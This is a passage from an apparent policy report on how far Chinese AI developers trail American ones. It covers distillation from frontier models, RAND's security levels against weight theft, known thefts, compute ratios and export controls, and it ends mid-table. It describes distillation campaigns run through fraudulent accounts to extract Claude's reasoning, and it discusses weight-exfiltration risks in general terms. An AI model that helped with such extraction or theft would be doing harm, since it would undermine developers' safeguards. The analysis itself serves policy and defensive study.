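Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word, not just the words it chose. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough for this, so outsiders have to work with finished text. The most useful text is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which is why many American developers hide it, according to *Adversarial Distillation*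 (2026) from CNAS, a think tank in Washington. CNAS adds that followers can use a stronger model to clean their training data or grade their own model's work.

Copying answers costs far less than discovering how to produce them, because the distiller pays only for the answers and not for the failed experiments, expert-written data and long training runs that the teacher's developer paid for. The distiller can reuse each answer as often as it likes, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. The teacher also runs on someone else's chips, which matters to a company that can't buy enough of its own. Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, reports that his team used millions of hours of chip time to generate training data for it.

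### How much compute distillation saves

In the clearest public experiment, DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, totaling about four billion tokens (words or parts of words). Epoch AI collected the scores on two sets of math problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Active weights are those a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has many more weights in total than active weights, so it is much larger than even the largest of the Qwen2.5 models.

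| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student matched the teacher on any test, and the smaller ones fell further behind. The smallest reached 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

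Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. It distrusts these figures because they differ so much. The large saving on MATH probably reflects skill at a particular kind of problem.

There is less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer weights. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

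Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses from this evidence that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In the earlier illustration, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needed 11 months to match the leader's current model if its compute grew fivefold each year. A threefold reduction would cut that to about five and a half months, within the range of most lags measured in 2026. If the follower's compute didn't grow, the time would fall from 28 months to about 15.

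These experiments used small student models, and DeepSeek was distilling its own model. A direct test would require training a large Chinese model twice, once with the American data and once without it. CNAS estimates that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the models nor the data.

### What the student has to practise for itself

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model has to produce the attempts itself, because another model's solutions may contain steps it would never have taken and don't show where it goes wrong. Producing the attempts uses most of the compute in this stage, so a follower can't avoid that computation by buying another model's answers.

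Distilled examples can still help a model get started. A model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, and a few thousand worked solutions may get it to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that even this help isn't essential. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a plain pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Beren thinks it is harder to build varied practice problems and reliable ways to check the answers, which a follower has to do itself either way.

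If a follower had the leaders' models mark its student model's attempts, it would be using distillation in reinforcement learning. American analysts disagree about whether this matters. CNAS considers a strong grader valuable for long tasks, such as converting a whole program to another language. Lambert replied on an Interconnects podcast that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that having a model like Claude Fable 5 mark them would be ruinously expensive and slow.

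The newest model may not be the best teacher. Researchers who build open training sets have repeatedly tried replacing an old teacher, QwQ-32B, with much stronger ones, but the students fail to improve, and Lambert says nobody has worked out why. If the same is true for large developers, withholding the newest models would hurt them less than one might expect.

### Records of use by Chinese developers

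On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* recounts a similar accusation that Anthropic made against Alibaba in June.

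| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The other American companies have disclosed less. According to CNAS, OpenAI has named Chinese developers and described a "maturing ecosystem" of distillation. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not explicitly say who was behind it. All these counts come from companies that consider themselves victims, and they include only the activity those companies noticed.

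Lambert estimated that the exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Most of the tokens went to MiniMax. In Interconnects, he considers the total enough to improve a model noticeably, provided that the developer can work out how to use it, because Olmo 3's entire supervised fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share was much smaller, at 150,000 exchanges. This was less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to distil R1, and Lambert expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

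MiniMax's behaviour is better evidence of the value of a new teacher model than the totals are. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newer model was worth switching to, whatever the academic experiments suggest.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further than the companies had, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the list and calling distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. The agencies based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and published no measurement of how much the student models had gained. The report also lists GPT-5 among the models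 DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so the list can at best describe later versions.

The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot answered a similar White House accusation by pointing out that the two models were released only 37 days apart. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. Mowshowitz thinks in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". Thirty-seven days is too short to train a model of that size from scratch on Fable's outputs, but Moonshot could still have added some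 of them near the end of training.

The companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

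### The American crackdown

The US government was slow to turn its complaints into penalties. In April 2026, the White House promised in a memorandum to help companies defend themselves, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July but got no firm commitments. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation by mid-October.

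The companies could act faster. In October, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation with the model. The September advisory had recommended that developers share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them to make the data less useful.

These defences seem to have had some effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An anonymous source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting chips abroad threatened to push the release into 2027. The delay before the chip limits was therefore about a month, and the safeguards caused only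 part of it. Z.ai still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, on November 23.

After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If only one or two companies defend against distillation, a determined follower can therefore turn to other companies' models. Lambert doubted in February that anyone could block distillation completely as long as companies sold access to their best models.

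### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei argued that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

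Benchmark scores can't show whether Chinese developers relied on distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. One would expect this if the developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had limited resources and concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

Much of the argument therefore depends on what Chinese developers would do without answers from American models. China has few companies like the American ones that hire experts to write training data, and CNAS takes this as a sign of dependence on American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, confirms that the industry barely exists but predicts that one will appear if there is demand. Such a business needs cheap labour and organisation,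 but no technology that China can't make. Losing the American answers would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax more than Alibaba or ByteDance, which rely less on distillation and can draw on data from their other businesses.

Lambert thinks distillation helps a follower catch up by a few months in a particular field where the leaders are far ahead, and that it matters less as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggested that closing off both distillation and illicit access to chips might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company did not say how much of that lead would come from stopping distillation.

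Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic would gain from weaker competitors, Lambert builds open models, and Beren works at Zyphra, which itself distils other developers' models. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, has noted that people who estimate the importance of distillation rarely justify their estimates with numbers. The Chinese companies' willingness to go to so much trouble suggests that distillation helps, but it is cheap, so they would probably do it even for a modest gain.

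### What a pause would cut off

A student model that only imitates its teacher has little chance of surpassing it. The White House memorandum quoted in Lebovic (2026), *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, made the same point about models made by unauthorised distillation. Lebovic disputes it, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Lambert recalls that Claude's mid-sized Sonnet model once overtook the larger Opus, largely, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled versions of Opus into it. In such cases, though, the developer does more than imitate one teacher, for example by adding reinforcement learning, newer methods or answers from several teachers.

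If the leaders keep training but stop releasing stronger models, followers lose access to better teachers. They can go on distilling the models already on sale, but they will have less and less left to learn from them. In the simple model of catching up, if distillation supplies half of what a follower gains by copying and nothing replaces it, the gap grows from four months towards eight, reaching five to seven months after a year. For the gap to settle at twelve months, distillation would have to supply two thirds of those gains.

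A single company that withheld its models would achieve much less. Followers would switch to its competitors' models, as Moonshot did. They could also learn from one another, since Chinese developers that distill American models often publish the resulting weights.

If the leaders stop training but leave their existing models on the market, distillation can continue. It may even become easier, because the follower can spend months learning to use one teacher well without a newer model making that work obsolete. Better defences during the pause would help only a little if the follower does most of its own research. In the same simple model, removing half the copying on the day the leader stops adds about a week to the catch-up time of a follower with an independent pace of 0.8. It adds about a month if the pace is 0.5, and three months if it is 0.2.

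## Security assessments and known thefts

A follower that steals a model's weights gets the original rather than the weaker copy that distillation usually produces, so it closes the gap at once without doing any research. No theft of a leading American developer's frontier weights had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026, but outside assessments suggest that these companies could not stop a determined state from stealing them.

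### What a thief gets

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, explains that weights are the main target for thieves because they embody the compute, data and methods that make a frontier model expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only chips and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

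Stealing a model's weights also removes most of the obstacles to distillation. The thief can see the model's hidden reasoning and the probability it gives to every possible next word. The thief can also generate as many answers as its chips allow, and the developer can't cut off access by banning an account.

Stolen methods and trade secrets help a follower more slowly than stolen weights do, because the follower still has to train a model with them. But they can help with later models too, which raises the follower's independent pace for as long as they remain useful. Stolen weights don't raise that pace unless the stolen model speeds up the follower's research.

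Methods are also harder to guard than weights. According to RAND, many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use a model don't need to be able to copy them, so a company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that store them. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would hamper legitimate work.

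### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

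| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the top countries can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
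| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for attackers at the level of SL4 or SL5, so a company can be well protected against criminals and still be exposed to states. During a pause, SL4 might be enough unless a government made stealing the leader's model one of its few top priorities, in which case the company would need SL5.

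RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Reaching it would also require companies to keep weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, and some of the work could take years. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, extra time for security would do little to stop the most capable states.

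RAND made these judgements before AI hacking skills jumped in 2026, and it warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change. Better models help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, but they do less to protect a company from an employee who takes a bribe.

### How secure the leading companies are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists weight protection as a common element. Such policies describe goals and measures but don't show how well the measures work. For example, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, a company standard separate from RAND's SL3, includes weight security. It is meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

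Outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who helped write a proposed standard for SL5, estimated in the FAR.AI talk *Security* that most were moving from SL2 to SL3 and perhaps a few were starting on SL4. Thiergart pointed out that the companies don't publish this information, so outsiders can't easily check either estimate.

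The most recent evidence is a statement by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said that training the next generation of models would require better security and alignment than the company had when it decided to pause pretraining. He did not say which of RAND's security levels Anthropic had reached.

Few companies have planned for SL5. When *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* appeared, only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect weights against states, and it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

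*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of detailed requirements in May. The web edition lists 43 security controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because companies have to plan these years ahead. The target is protection against states by 2028 or 2029, so SL5 is more than a year away even on its supporters' timetable.

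### The public record

In the best-documented case of theft, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, this was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

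Ding took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Department of Justice does not mention any stolen model weights. A trailing developer could benefit from plans for a data centre only after obtaining the chips and building the facility, so this theft could not have closed a gap immediately.

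The other well-known case is an intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report, says a hacker read an internal forum and took details about the design of OpenAI's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

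RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Neither was a closed frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The US agencies' September accusations against Chinese developers concerned distillation, not stolen weights.

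The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion in April of that year but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the press reported it more than a year later. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that stole a model could also run it in secret.

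Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen frontier model weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would be public by now. If no theft has been made public, their estimate should fall only to about 26%.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. Moonshot and MiniMax queried Claude millions of times through fraudulent accounts, which they would have had little reason to do if they had its weights. Their public models also remain months behind. This suggests that commercial developers don't routinely receive stolen frontier models, but a security service could have one without sharing it.

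### A stationary target

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own models safe. This plan works only if China can't close the gap in the meantime by stealing American technology.

A pause makes an early theft more valuable. In a continuing race, the leader soon builds something better than the stolen model and the gap reopens. If the leader has stopped, the thief catches up immediately and can start to pull ahead. The table, made for this report as an illustration, applies the simple model of catching up to a follower that starts four months behind. It assumes that the follower steals the leader's best model on the day the leader stops, and that the stolen model doesn't speed up the follower's research.

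| Independent pace | Time the theft saves in a continuing race | Time it saves if the leader stops | Follower's lead after a twelve-month stop, no theft | Same, with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 months | 4.5 months | 6.0 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 5.5 months | 3.2 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.2 | 4 months | 8.0 months | 0.8 months | 2.4 months |

A pause reduces the expected benefit of such an early theft only if the security work it allows lowers the chance of theft enough to offset the extra value. That chance must fall by about a tenth if the follower's independent pace is 0.8, by just over a quarter if it is 0.5, and by half if it is 0.2.

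The leader's weights then become less valuable to the follower as it catches up by other means. In the same model, a theft saves more time than it would in a continuing race only if it happens soon after the stop, within about two weeks for the most independent follower, six weeks for the middle one, and four months for the least independent. Security therefore matters most at the start of a pause, before the company has had much time to improve it. The weights would stay valuable much longer to criminals and to countries far behind the frontier. Unreleased models would also be worth more to a thief than the four-month gap implies.

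A long pause also gives attackers time to plan and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven attempts would succeed is about 52%. But attackers can also keep trying if the race continues, because a company's employees, buildings and networks don't all change when it trains a new model.

### Time to improve security

Parrack lists better protection against espionage among the benefits of slowing down, and thinks the companies would probably need help to defend against a state. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it gave better security for its model weights as one of its two main reasons. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to security, alignment and related projects.

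A company can improve security without pausing, so the security benefit of a pause is only the improvement that would not have happened otherwise, though that could still be substantial. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but try not to slow development. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Such measures are easier to accept when a company is not hurrying to train its next model.

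In a pause of a few weeks, a company could probably reduce the number of copies of its weights and the number of people with access to them. Redesigning data centres and developing new security hardware would take much longer. A six-week delay might therefore help against criminals and insiders, but it could not take a company from SL3 to SL5.

A leader that paused could also disconnect its strongest unreleased models from outside networks, as RAND recommends at SL5 for weights not in production use, but it would have to stop using them for everyday work. Models it continued to sell would remain more exposed because customers reach them over the internet.

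If only one company pauses to improve its security, thieves can try to steal a similar model from another leading company. The American lead over China is therefore only as secure as the least protected company with a frontier model. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues that protecting weights becomes more important as distillation gets harder, because Chinese developers who can no longer distil a model might steal its weights instead.

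## Chip counts and the record of export controls

A state that steals a frontier model still needs chips to run it, and many more to train a successor. Chips are harder to copy than ideas or weights, and a leader that stops its research keeps its chips. Estimates from late 2026 put American AI compute at roughly seven to nine times China's. But Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier, so a lead in chips evidently doesn't produce an equally large lead in models.

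### What a follower needs chips for

Developers need chips to test ideas, including copied ones, so a developer with fewer chips tests fewer ideas or waits longer for results. The final training run then occupies many chips for weeks or months.

Once a model is ready, serving customers takes chips that researchers also need. An agent that works for hours needs far more computation than a chatbot that replies once. A developer short of chips has to slow its research or turn customers away, and turning them away leaves it less money for chips. CNAS (2025) expected advantages in training, deployment and experiments to reinforce one another, and so widen the American lead as export controls took hold.

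A country with much less compute can still train a model close to the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China can come close by concentrating its chips on a few models, but it then has to try fewer approaches, support fewer leading companies and serve fewer users at home and abroad.

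### How large is the gap?

Parrack estimated in October 2026 that the United States had about nine times as much AI compute as China. In November, Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, put the ratio at about seven. In May, Anthropic cited a study projecting that the ratio would be about 11 if the United States tightened its restrictions.

The gap between individual developers can be smaller or larger than the gap between countries. By Parrack's figures, a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This is smaller than the national gap, probably because more large companies share the American total. But Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance.

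A ratio of 3.5 fits the measured lags better than a ratio of ten. In the earlier illustration, where the follower's compute grows fivefold each year, the follower needs 11 months to match the leader's current model if the leader has ten times as much training compute, but just under six months if the leader has 3.5 times as much.

Chip production is much more lopsided. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those from other Chinese makers, such as Cambricon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared individual chips and found that the best American ones were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. It projected that they would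 be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

The largest data centres show a similar difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

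| What the estimate compares | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All US and Chinese compute, 2025 (77% and 12%) | About 6 | RAND |
| All US and Chinese compute, November 2026 | About 7 | Freedom Frequency |
| All US and Chinese AI compute, October 2026 | About 9 | Parrack |
| The same, if the US tightened its controls | About 11 | Anthropic |
| A leading US developer and a Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 | Parrack |
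| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Z.ai together | Over 10 | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 | Anthropic |

The ratio between the countries is much lower than the ratio between the two companies' output because Chinese developers also use American chips. Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, the ratio between the countries would probably move towards the ratio between the companies.

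### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The US also continued to allow some sales of less powerful chips. IFP, an American think tank, warned that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, enough to more than double China's stock of that model.

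Smugglers have also supplied China with advanced American chips. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing such chips to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained what was then its latest model on banned chips.

Renting chips was simpler, because American law covered their sale but not their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

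Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much computing power Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia and others have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022. At the upper limit, Chinese companies would be using nearly half of them and the American lead would almost disappear. The true figure is probably lower, but the range is wide enough to make any single ratio of American to Chinese computing power doubtful.

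### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US government moved to close the rental loophole. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese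 customers. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because buyers might pass the chips on.

By early December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the government could still grant many of them licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as suddenly facing pressure from both this rule and the campaign against distillation.

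The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to need 12 months or more between major releases, instead of its usual six or so, if the rule cuts off all its overseas compute. A longer interval could also mean a bigger improvement in each release. But if Moonshot's own research ran at half its usual speed, the effect on a pause would be considerable. The table below, an illustration made for this report, applies that slowdown to the simple model of catching up. The follower starts four months behind, loses half of its research speed on the day the leader stops, and copies as effectively as before.

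| Independent pace before the loss | Catch-up time, full research speed | Catch-up time, half speed | Follower's lead after a twelve-month stop, full speed | Same, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 8.1 months | 6.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.5 | 5.5 months | 8.8 months | 3.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 0.2 | 8.0 months | 11.0 months | 0.8 months | 0.1 months |

Losing the chips adds three to four months to the catch-up time in each case. The effect is larger in a long stop, where the loss removes at least about three quarters of the follower's eventual lead. The delay could be longer, because copying also takes compute. It could be shorter for other Chinese developers, which may rent less than Moonshot does or have more chips at home.

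### Why did the lag stay small?

Chinese models trailed American ones by 14 months in May 2024, on Epoch AI's index, and by four to seven months on most measures in 2026. Because the gap narrowed under export controls, critics see this as evidence that the controls failed, or even that scarcity made Chinese developers better at using the chips they had. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argued that a shortage of chips probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have since published. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites analysts who credit efficiency as well as distillation.

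Anthropic credits the controls for the American lead and says the lead is small because of smuggling, rented chips and distillation. It thinks better methods multiply the value of compute but don't replace it, since developers need compute to find them. This is plausible, but it makes the controls hard to judge by the size of the lead, because a large lead would count as evidence that they worked and a small one as evidence of loopholes. The November rule is a better test, because Anthropic's explanation will look much weaker if the government enforces the rule and Chinese developers keep up anyway.

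Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between the two countries hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap between their models hasn't either. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the controls worked. The gap in compute for individual training runs has grown, though not dramatically. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the overall compute gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

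A lack of money may also hold Chinese developers back. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Chinese companies couldn't afford many more chips, lifting the controls would help them less than the compute ratio suggests. But IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that chip bans were.

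### The case against controls

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. Ding mainly objects to Anthropic's expectation that AI will transform the balance of power by about 2028. A change that soon would make a temporary advantage in chips very valuable, but Ding's historical research found that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes at least ten years, China has time to build its own advanced chips and a supply chain that future American controls can't reach, and the controls may speed up both.

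Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it accelerates its own development. METR's findings at Anthropic make that possibility harder to dismiss. But faster progress inside an AI company doesn't mean armies and businesses will adopt the results just as quickly.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and argues that tighter controls undermine cooperation with China on safety. The damage would be especially serious if a negotiated pause relied on monitoring built into chips, because the United States would have less say over that monitoring once Chinese developers trained on Chinese chips. Controls that make a one-sided pause less risky could therefore make a joint pause harder to verify. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises the belief behind the controls, that the first country to build human-level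 AI wins everything.

Most participants in the dispute have money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to deprive of chips. Nvidia sells the chips, and Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance when the US could keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese executives who complain of a shortage want to buy more chips. Their complaints are still some evidence that the controls hurt, since admitting a shortage can put off customers and investors.

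Controls on Chinese developers also do little to stop their models from spreading. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure hosts these models. Once Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, other companies can supply the chips to run it.

### How quickly China could make its own chips

Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced circuit-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and they struggle to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic therefore sees little sign that they will catch up soon. But Huawei's chips are already useful for serving customers. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend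 chips*. This use doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's in frontier training, but it can free a developer's Nvidia chips for research.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, projects the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies, including compute they rent. One scenario assumes that Washington lets them rent through American cloud companies, and the other assumes that it strictly limits renting, smuggling and sales.

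| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | Ratio in 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
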